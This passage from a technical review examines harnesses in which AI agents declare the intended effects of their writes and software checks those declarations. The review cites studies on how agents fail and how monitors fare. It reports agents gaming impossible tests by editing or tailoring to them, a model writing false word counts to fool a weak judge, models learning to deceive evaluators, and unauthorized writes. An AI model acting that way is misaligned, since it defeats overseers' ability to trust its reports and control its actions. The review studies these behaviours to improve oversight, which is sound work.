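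Tewari also assumes that repeated repairs make a plan harder to maintain, so that after enough of them a new plan is better. Measuring the damage first is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. For instance, if a wrong schema has invalidated every remaining batch, the agent needn't examine each one before replanning. The analysis is theoretical, and the costs it uses would be hard to estimate for a real migration.

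Experiments with travel plans support the idea that repair preserves more of what people have approved. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in finished itineraries. The table compares a planner that started again, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and a constraint solver, with a program that repaired the existing plan without a language model:

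| | Success, one disruption | Changes | Success, several disruptions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |

After one disruption, repairing the plan worked as well as making a new one and took far fewer changes. New plans succeeded slightly more often after several disruptions. None of the trips had begun, so the comparison doesn't cover the particular problems of a half-finished task.

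Giving up can also be difficult to get right. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no valid itinerary existed. The planner recognized all of these with Gemini, but only 68% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tewari's model for repeated disruptions allows W to be negative, which fits the migration that stopped after six batches, because abandoning that task would require moving the 600,000 addresses back.

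## What the check catches and what it misses

A mismatch arises only when an error makes the declaration differ from what the harness can see. The table sorts errors by where they enter, with examples from the task of cancelling 38 test orders:

| Where the error enters | Example | Does a mismatch arise? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the state | the agent thinks that order 20164 is unpaid | yes, if the declaration names the fact | a probe reads the live payment records |
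| Command | the filter lacks the test-account condition | yes, if the expected orders come from another source | the command selects different orders |
| Hidden effect | a trigger puts the goods back into stock | yes, inside the observation boundary | the declaration allows no other change |
| Reading of the request | the user meant only one team's test orders | no | the agent declares and cancels the same wrong orders |
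| Aim | the agent cancels orders to cover up a fraud | no | the agent can describe a harmful act accurately |
| Declaration | the agent calls a deletion a read-only query | yes, if the harness can test the false part | the harness can't test a false reason |
| Place of the effect | the shop's server emails 38 buyers | no | the harness has no record of the emails |
| Sum of many steps | the agent cancels a few real orders every day | no | each step fits its own declaration |

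### Mistakes about the system

The check is strongest against false beliefs about the state, because a probe doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents come to act on such beliefs in AppWorld, a test environment with nine simulated everyday apps. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, the agent had never read the information it needed, and in another 10 it had read the information but acted against it. In the paper's opening example, a user wants the items on an emailed checklist, but the agent orders everything in the shopping cart, including three other items that were already there. If the agent had declared the items it expected to order, a probe of the cart would have revealed the three extras.

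A probe tests only the facts that someone thought to include. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents may continue even when decisive evidence is missing.

A command can also go wrong after the model has written it correctly. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,828 shell calls from real work sessions on Windows. Of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% before they reached the shell. When it altered backslashes, the wrong command ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. Other routes to the shell strip quotation marks, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. All ten harnesses in the study altered some calls. A harness that derives its probes from the agent's text may therefore test a command that never runs. It should derive them from the text that the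 receiving program gets, and still compare the actual effects with those the agent stated.

Models can introduce the same kind of error when they pass on a query. *MongoBench* gave four models a tool for running a given database filter. On 28% of the items, Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran a filter that passed a check for equivalence to the original. In one case, it put extra quotation marks around `v.0`, so the database looked for a field with that literal name instead of the first element of a list. The database returned the correct result for the altered filter. The harness, not the model, should therefore copy the filter from the write into the probe.

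Some wrong commands do nothing. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), models had to write SQL that followed a rule about the data. In 40 of 60 trials, they added a condition that makes the statement change zero rows if it would break the rule. The database returns no error when this happens, so an agent may treat the write as successful. If the agent first declared that it expected to change one row, the check would catch the mismatch immediately.

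### Looking for reasons why a write is wrong

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, tested a system that follows the order of declaring and then probing. Their system, BLACKSWAN, works as follows:

1. The model states in words what its next write should achieve.
2. Before running any query, it lists up to five specific ways in which the write could be wrong.
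3. It investigates these suspicions with read-only queries and marks each one as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.
4. A confirmed suspicion blocks the write, and the model drafts another.

Suppose a user wants to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. An agent looking for support will find the bill and the guest list, which both seem to justify the payment requests. It may find the message in which one guest cancelled if it instead checks whether the list is out of date.

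On 417 difficult AppWorld tasks, an open Qwen model completed 58.4% without checks and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. ACCORD, in which a separate agent looks for evidence that each write is right, reached 69.8% in its own paper and 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it. They also varied the two main features of BLACKSWAN, with the model's reasoning mode off:

| What the model asks | Points fixed in writing before testing | Points formed during testing |
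|---|---|---|
| How could this write be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

The left column is good evidence for committing to a declaration before any probe runs. But BLACKSWAN doesn't check the declaration mechanically. The same model writes the expectation, chooses the queries and judges the answers. BLACKSWAN also favours finishing the task over stopping. Deferred suspicions don't block a write, and after three redrafts the last draft runs even if the model has confirmed a suspicion against it.

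The most common error in these tests was leaving out a change that the task required. A check on writes can hardly detect this, because there is no command or declaration to compare. For instance, an agent asked to delete a payment card from every app may delete it from one and never look at the others. BLACKSWAN catches some omissions by checking for unfinished parts before the agent ends the task. It rejected the attempt to end the task in 20.7% of failed tasks and only 2.9% of successful ones. A harness could do something similar with a declaration for the whole task that lists every change required by the end.

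### Misread requests

An agent that misunderstands a request can still correctly predict the effect of its action. Suppose a user asks for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to go to Morgan Lee, and Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent picks one, states that it will go to Morgan, and sends it. The effect matches the prediction, so the agent doesn't halt, even though Morgan may have received the wrong email.

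*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes that the user hasn't authorized. Its test set, SABench, consists of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted writes, which a program compares with the writes the agent made. Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs contained an unauthorized write. The rate depended heavily on the type of trap in the task:

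| Trap | What the agent does wrong | A declaration that would match | Runs with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | forwards one of two similar emails without asking | this message goes to Morgan | 38.8% |
| Overreach | answers a customer and also comments on a linked ticket | one new comment on the ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | replies to an older or look-alike email | one reply to this email | 7.8% |
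| Cascade | moves a meeting and sends outside partners invitations that nobody requested | one invitation to each partner | 6.5% |

On the ambiguous tasks, any write a model made before asking a question counted as unauthorized. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they often guessed anyway.

SABench didn't require declarations, so it can't show how many of these runs a check would have halted. But the agent chose the tool call and arguments for every write that SABench flagged, so it could have declared each one accurately. A mismatch would arise only if the agent had also confused its tools, for example by declaring that it would cancel one meeting and then cancelling the whole series.

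Rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The results don't include the newest models as of December 2026. The paper also reports unauthorized writes in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. That figure is hard to interpret because runs on ambiguous tasks always count as reaching the goal. Excluding those tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. A declaration can't settle the other cases, because the disagreement is about what the user would want.

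The best reply to all this is that a user who reads the declaration may notice the wrong email. SABench contains a partial test of this idea, on 115 of the tasks. One added instruction made the agent list all its intended writes before acting, and another made it ask before any write that was external or had a target the user hadn't named:

| Share of runs with an unauthorized write | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
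|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 18.3% | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| List the writes first | 13.0% | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| Ask first | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The list clearly helped only Qwen, but nobody read it, so the experiment tested only how writing a declaration affects the agent, not whether reading one helps the user. Asking first helped all three models, but it reduced the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 reached the goal from 95.7% to 79.1%. The 45 ambiguous tasks always count as reached, so the entire drop came from the other 70, where the rate fell from about 93% to 66%. However, nobody answered the agents' questions, and many of those tasks would have continued with a real user.

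Whether a user notices a misreading depends on the wording of the declaration. "Forward message 4417" reveals nothing, while "forward Alice's email of 3 March, with the draft budget attached" gives the user a chance. The harness can help by searching for other objects that fit the user's words:

```
request   "Alice's Q3 Plan email"            implies one message
probe     from Alice, subject "Q3 Plan"      2 messages   ->  ask the user
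```

The check turns one kind of misreading into a mismatch that software can detect. It would miss the extra comment on the ticket, because the agent chose the right ticket but had no permission to write there. Wang and colleagues require the agent to quote the words that authorize each write, which is more useful against overreach. If the same suspicion comes back unresolved in draft after draft, Oh and colleagues suggest that the request itself is probably ambiguous and the agent should ask for clarification.

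### Cheating in plain sight

Some agents know that their action isn't what the user wants. The closest test of agent-written declarations in this situation is EPISTEME, the harness by Bobadilla and colleagues that demands a type and a reason for every shell command. The model has to choose one of seven types:

| Type | Meaning | May it change files? |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | look at something | no |
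| test-hypothesis | try out an idea | no |
| verify | repeat a known check on finished work | no |
| setup | prepare the environment | yes |
| change-state | make a lasting change that belongs to the result | yes |
| revert | undo an earlier change that proved wrong | yes |
| cleanup | remove temporary files that the agent created | yes |

The harness computes a fingerprint of every file in the workspace before and after the call, and a program compares the changes with the type. It reports a contradiction if a read-only command changed a file, if a revert touched a file that no earlier change-state call had changed, or if a cleanup altered a file or deleted one that the agent hadn't created. For example:

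```
declared    test-hypothesis
command     sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py     (turns line 22 into a comment)
effect      test.py has changed             ->  contradiction
```

The 206 programming tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the description of the task. In half the tasks, one test expects a wrong value. In the other half, two tests expect different values for the same input. An honest agent should report the fault, and one that makes the tests pass has either changed them or tailored its code to them. Of 412 runs with two open models, 400 finished:

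| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs that cheated | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Stated reason disclosed the cheating | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| File changes contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three runs with a contradiction were also among the 44, so the mechanical comparison found no cheating that wasn't already evident from the reasons.

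The main cause is that the comparison applied only to shell commands. Agents mostly edited files with separate tools for writing and editing, and for these the harness filled in "change-state" itself, so the agent made no declaration that its action could contradict. The two models made 1,989 such edits, compared with 98 shell commands that they declared as change-state. In 33 of the 49 runs, the agent cheated by tailoring its code, always through a file tool.

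Requiring a type for file edits would have closed this gap but probably wouldn't have caught much more. An agent that replaces a formula with a table of expected answers can truthfully declare a change of state. The seven types, like the declaration "some rows change", are too broad to rule out the wrong change. The frame condition "the test files stay the same" would work better against the 16 runs that altered the tests. EPISTEME does flag every change to a file the operator has protected, including an honest repair of a broken test, but the figures above don't count these flags.

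In the other 33 runs, even a complete list of changed files would match what the agent predicted. To catch these runs, the harness would need a postcondition that comes from the task description instead of the agent and covers what the code does on inputs that aren't in the tests.

The 44 disclosures suggest that a required reason can be more useful than a crude mechanical check, but they are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would do in practice. Bobadilla and colleagues first located the calls that carried out each cheat, and two people then judged whether the reasons for those calls disclosed it. A supervisor who didn't know where to look would have to read the reasons for all 6,998 calls. The study also doesn't report how often honest runs would have looked suspicious to such a supervisor.

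### Agents that learn what passes

The agents in EPISTEME had little to gain from hiding their cheating, because the harness only recorded its findings and let the work continue. If a developer instead trains agents on tasks where a halt means failure, the agents may learn to declare whatever passes, most easily by being vague or leaving out anything that would fail the check. No published experiment appears to have trained agents against a declaration check, so the evidence comes from related settings.

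*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI trained a model to write texts in which each sentence had a prescribed number of words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The trained model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length. In the published example, the first sentence marked this way has 11 words. The false declaration worked because the judge didn't check it against the sentence. A short program that counts words would have rejected it, which is a strong argument for using ordinary code to make the comparison.

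Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may help only for a while. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained small models that could earn rewards by deceiving their evaluator. When the monitor stayed the same, deception first fell and then rose again. It fell further when they kept training the monitor alongside the agent and added fixed software checks. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that training can also lead a model to write plausible justifications for breaking its rules, and that these convince smaller monitors.

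Other results are more encouraging. In the word-count case, OpenAI also asked the model for a separate report after each answer and rewarded that report only for honesty. In these reports the model admitted that its counts were wrong, and its admissions became more accurate during training even as it deceived the judge more often. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a model trained this way broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak taught agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

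These reports come after the action, so they can't replace a check before it. They do suggest that developers training an agent to write declarations should reward honest reporting separately from task success, because an agent that gets more reward whenever its declaration passes has a reason to weaken the declaration. An honest agent can still misread a request. OpenAI found that almost all the cases where its model failed to admit a fault came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed.

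An agent with a harmful aim can pass the check without lying. To leak a customer list, it can declare one email to one address with one attachment, and the declaration will be correct. Only a rule about which effects are allowed, or a person who objects to the email, can stop it. Althoubi states this limit for the checker of shell commands and file edits, which assumes an agent that makes mistakes but isn't malicious.

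### Effects out of sight and harm in small steps

An honest and careful agent can still cause damage in places the harness doesn't check. When Zheng and colleagues had a guard check only a file's own database row, it allowed every deletion of a file that another table still referenced.

Bobadilla and colleagues avoided this by running their agents in a sandbox without network access, so any lasting change had to land in the folder that the harness monitored. This is practical for programming tasks, but the operator of a shop's live system can't cut every connection, so some effects will remain undetermined.

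Damage can also accumulate from steps that are each harmless. Suppose an agent may pay refunds of up to 50 without approval and pays 35 to a different customer forty times in a day. Each payment fits its declaration, but together they come to 1,400. The harness can catch this only if it keeps a total:

```
daily budget for refunds                     500
after refund 14                              490   ->  allow
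refund 15 would bring the total to           525   ->  halt
```

A budget of this kind is enforceable in Schneider's sense, but it needs to count across sessions and agents, or the count will restart at zero with the agent's next copy. It also has to cover the right quantity, since a limit on refunds wouldn't stop an agent from giving away the same money as discount codes.

### The missing experiment

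As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the central step of the procedure. In that step, an agent declares how many objects a write will change and which ones, and software checks both with queries before allowing the write. Researchers have tested the parts separately.

The strictest comparisons of agents' own predictions come from puzzle games. *Kepler* (2026) describes a tool that predicts the next screen from the agent's own model of the game, makes the move and cancels the rest of the plan if the screen looks different. If the agent's model makes no prediction, the move goes ahead with a label saying that it is unverified, so a mistaken plan can continue. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar program, which the agent could bypass because it also had direct access to the game. In *ANTE* (2026),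 a coding agent forecasts the outcome of a check before running it, and the harness then confirms or refutes the forecast. The table compares some of this work with the experiments on writes:

| Experiment | Who states the effect | What tests the statement | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | the agent, in words | the same model, with read-only queries | before the write |
| Bobadilla and colleagues | the agent, as one of seven types | a program, from file changes | after the command |
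| Shan and colleagues | software, from the text of the command | a program, with read-only queries | before the command |
| Zhang and colleagues (EffectMatch) | the application | a program, from the actual effects | before the commit |
| *MongoBench* | the agent, as a list of documents | a program, by running the query | no write takes place |
| *Kepler* | the agent's model of the game | a program, from the next screen | after each move |

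A direct test would need agents' own mistakes, because planted faults tend to be ones the designers know how to detect. It would also have to count the correct writes that the harness halts. In MongoBench, where each collection held about eight documents, four models named exactly the right documents for only 70 to 92% of the items without running the query. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they usually listed too many documents, while Claude Opus 4.8 more often listed too few. An agent that wrote its object list without running a query would therefore cause frequent false halts.

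## What the procedure costs

The procedure takes machine time, model time and tokens, engineering work, and people's attention, and the harness blocks some tasks by mistake. Machine time has the most precise measurements, but it is probably the smallest of these five drawbacks.

### Machine time

Most checks take a few milliseconds:

| Check | Median time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EffectMatch, whole check | 1.08 ms added | 18 business tasks in a local simulator |
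| EffectMatch, comparison alone | 2.92 ms | 500 effects, all in memory |
| EffectMatch, certifying the observation boundary | 15.16 ms added | one PostgreSQL operation with five effects |
| StateMirror | 1.50 ms | 2,508 actions by coding agents |
| Althoubi's command checker | 2.55 ms | shell commands for tools whose help text it has already read |

Zhang and colleagues report that EffectMatch made the business tasks take 4.35 times as long, though a typical task finished in under a millisecond without it. Certifying the boundary raised the time for the PostgreSQL operation from 13.29 to 29.13 ms. Nearly all the increase came from opening two new connections to read the database's settings, so a better implementation could probably avoid much of it.

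Some checks are much slower than the median. One in twenty StateMirror checks took more than 0.3 seconds, and the slowest took 11.7 seconds. Althoubi's checker can take almost 3 seconds the first time it handles a tool, because it has to extract the options from the tool's help text.

EffectMatch's timings also leave out model calls and remote services. Probing an online shop takes as long as the shop's server takes to respond, and counting rows in a huge table without a suitable index can take minutes. Other users may have to wait too, since EffectMatch locks the tables it checks. If it held the locks for 20 ms per write, at most 50 such writes could go through per second.

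### Tokens and model time

Using a language model as the checker takes far more time and tokens. The three models that Shan and colleagues compared with StateMirror took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action and used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens on each, while StateMirror used no tokens. The models also caught fewer of the bad actions. An operator who has a second model approve every declaration should expect roughly similar delays and token use.

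Even if ordinary code makes the comparison, the agent still has to write the declaration. No published study appears to have measured what a full declaration costs, but a rough estimate is possible with these assumptions:

- The agent makes 20 calls, and 6 of them change something. This matches the coding runs by Bobadilla and colleagues, in which 2,126 of 6,998 calls (30%) changed the state.
- A declaration is 400 tokens long, and the model writes 80 tokens per second.
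- The declaration stays in the conversation, so the model reads it again at every later call.
- The writes are spread evenly over the run.

| | Declare every call | Declare only the writes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Tokens read again later | 76,000 | 22,800 |
| Time spent writing | 100 seconds | 30 seconds |

Exempting reads therefore removes 70% of the overhead. The share would differ for other kinds of work, and many edits by coding agents need only the short declaration for small, reversible writes. Even in the lower-overhead column, writing one declaration takes 5 seconds, thousands of times as long as a typical StateMirror check.

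Most of the tokens come from rereading declarations. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, and the harness can avoid most of the rereading by replacing each declaration with a one-line verdict after the write. Listing 10,000 orders in a declaration would take 30,000 tokens at three tokens per order number, so for long lists the declaration should refer to a list that the harness stores with it.

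Checks can also save tokens, because an agent that makes a bad call uses tokens to find out what went wrong. In the older recordings that Shan and colleagues examined, recovering from a false assumption took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of cases, the agent never successfully retried the command.

They then tested whether blocking such calls saves work. In 79 of 475 bug-fixing runs with a Qwen model, StateMirror found a false assumption that justified blocking the call. Shan and colleagues replayed each of these runs up to the bad call, blocked it, and let the agent continue:

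| Average per task | Warnings only logged | Bad calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds (−15.8%) |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 (−6.0%) |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 (−11.8%) |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

The agents solved the same number of tasks with less work, but the percentages apply only to runs in which the check found something. Averaged over all 475 runs, the saving was about 16,000 tokens per run. StateMirror achieves this saving without a declaration. Written declarations would use about 25,000 tokens in the estimate above, so they might use more tokens than they save even if they prevented the same errors. The main reason to require them is to prevent damage.

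### Engineering

StateMirror consists of 5,800 lines of code and covers only bug fixing in Python projects. Supporting another programming language would need new code for extracting and testing the conditions. For a company's own tools, someone has to write the postconditions and probes and set up observers, the routines that record actual effects.

This work continues as the software changes. Suppose the shop adds a table of store credits and a trigger that adds a row to it whenever someone cancels an order. Somebody must then add the table to the observation boundary and decide whether the new row is an acceptable side effect. EffectMatch will not run if it finds an unregistered database function, so a routine software update can stop every protected write.

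The study by Weng and colleagues of 40 open-source agent systems gives some idea of which checks developers write in practice. It concerns conditions on the model's replies, which are easier to check than effects on a database. These are some of the most common things that the programs did after a reply:

| What the code does | Number of constraints |
|---|---|
| Extract the usable part of the reply | 557 |
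| Handle errors and retry | 479 |
| Check the format and data types | 284 |
| Require approval before using the output | 185 |
| Check that a value is on a list or within a range | 114 |

The two most common entries mainly keep the program running. The last entry is the closest to what a declaration needs, and it is the rarest. Code enforced 97% of the constraints that the programs placed on replies, but 72% of the postconditions that Weng and colleagues expected were missing or inadequate. In a system called JARVIS, for example, the model was supposed to choose from a short list of tools. In all five test runs, it chose a tool that wasn't on the list, and the program accepted the choice because the tool was in the full catalogue.

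Some checks existed but had no effect. An optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks a model whether a tool call is allowed, but the program allowed the call if the reply was empty or unreadable. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check refused a click, but the code that carried out the click never read the decision. A harness could easily contain the same bugs, so its developers should test what happens when a probe fails as well as when it finds a mismatch.

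Repairs were often small. Weng and colleagues wrote patches for 38 faults they triggered in tests, ranging from 1 to 366 lines. All the patches stopped the original attack, but only 23 closed the gap completely. Finding the faults was much harder. The study used several AI agents and 17,428 human judgments, and only 114 of the 1,697 gaps it found contributed to a possible attack. A company with limited time should therefore start with the few tools that can do serious damage instead of writing a contract for every tool.

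### People's attention

A halt often requires a person's decision, as does a declaration that the user has to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how long such decisions take. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

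| Arrangement | Prompts | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and the person decides on the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person sets four rules beforehand | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each and still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Setting rules beforehand reduced the number of prompts, but didn't clearly save time and gave worse protection. Participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to the third group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but the results are a reason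 not to assume that people will look more carefully if they get fewer prompts.

Attention also seems to fade with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% overall. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome.

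Other studies describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people's 11,429 reviews of agents' code and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined, though better code could explain some of the rise in approval.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve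 more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as well as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will delete. A declaration such as "deletes 7,332 files, all inside the mirror" would be more useful to the user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, although this is only a correlation.

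The best way to save attention is to let software handle the matches and ask people only about halts. In the earlier example, the harness halted 28 of 1,000 writes. Approving all 1,000 at 8 seconds each would take 2.2 hours. In the same time, someone could spend almost five minutes on each halt, which is long enough to look up the orders and find out what went wrong.

### Blocked tasks and rescued tasks

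Blocking calls can make an agent less useful, but can also help it finish the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested both effects in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using 50 tasks for a simulated airline whose tools don't enforce company policy. They added four gates, small programs that each read the database before a write and reject the call if it breaks a particular rule. The experiment tested probes with permanent preconditions written by people, since the agents didn't write declarations.

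| Model and number of runs | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 750 further runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates helped because 78% of the smaller model's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. A rejection gave the agent a chance to correct itself. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of the tasks with gates, up from 8% without them.

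The improvement for GPT-4o mini came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because the interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and the test was not repeated. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

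Gates did not help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be chance, but one gate had a bug that blocked corrected attempts the shop would have accepted. A harness should therefore avoid repeating checks that the service already makes reliably.

The quality of the individual gates varied enormously. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task, including those of a fifth gate that they left out of the main test:

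| Gate | Rejections | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the change follow the baggage rules? | 42 | 40 |
| Does the change follow the basic economy rules? (left out) | 18 | 3 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6. The rate rose even when the passenger gate was removed, though that gate never made a mistake, so some of these differences may be chance. But a task can also fail after a correct rejection. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks when gates rejected calls.

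An overall success rate can hide a bad rule. The four gates together looked like a clear improvement even though the baggage gate was almost always wrong. Operators should keep a separate record for each rule and have someone review a sample of its rejections. A sample of ten would almost certainly have revealed the problem with the baggage gate.
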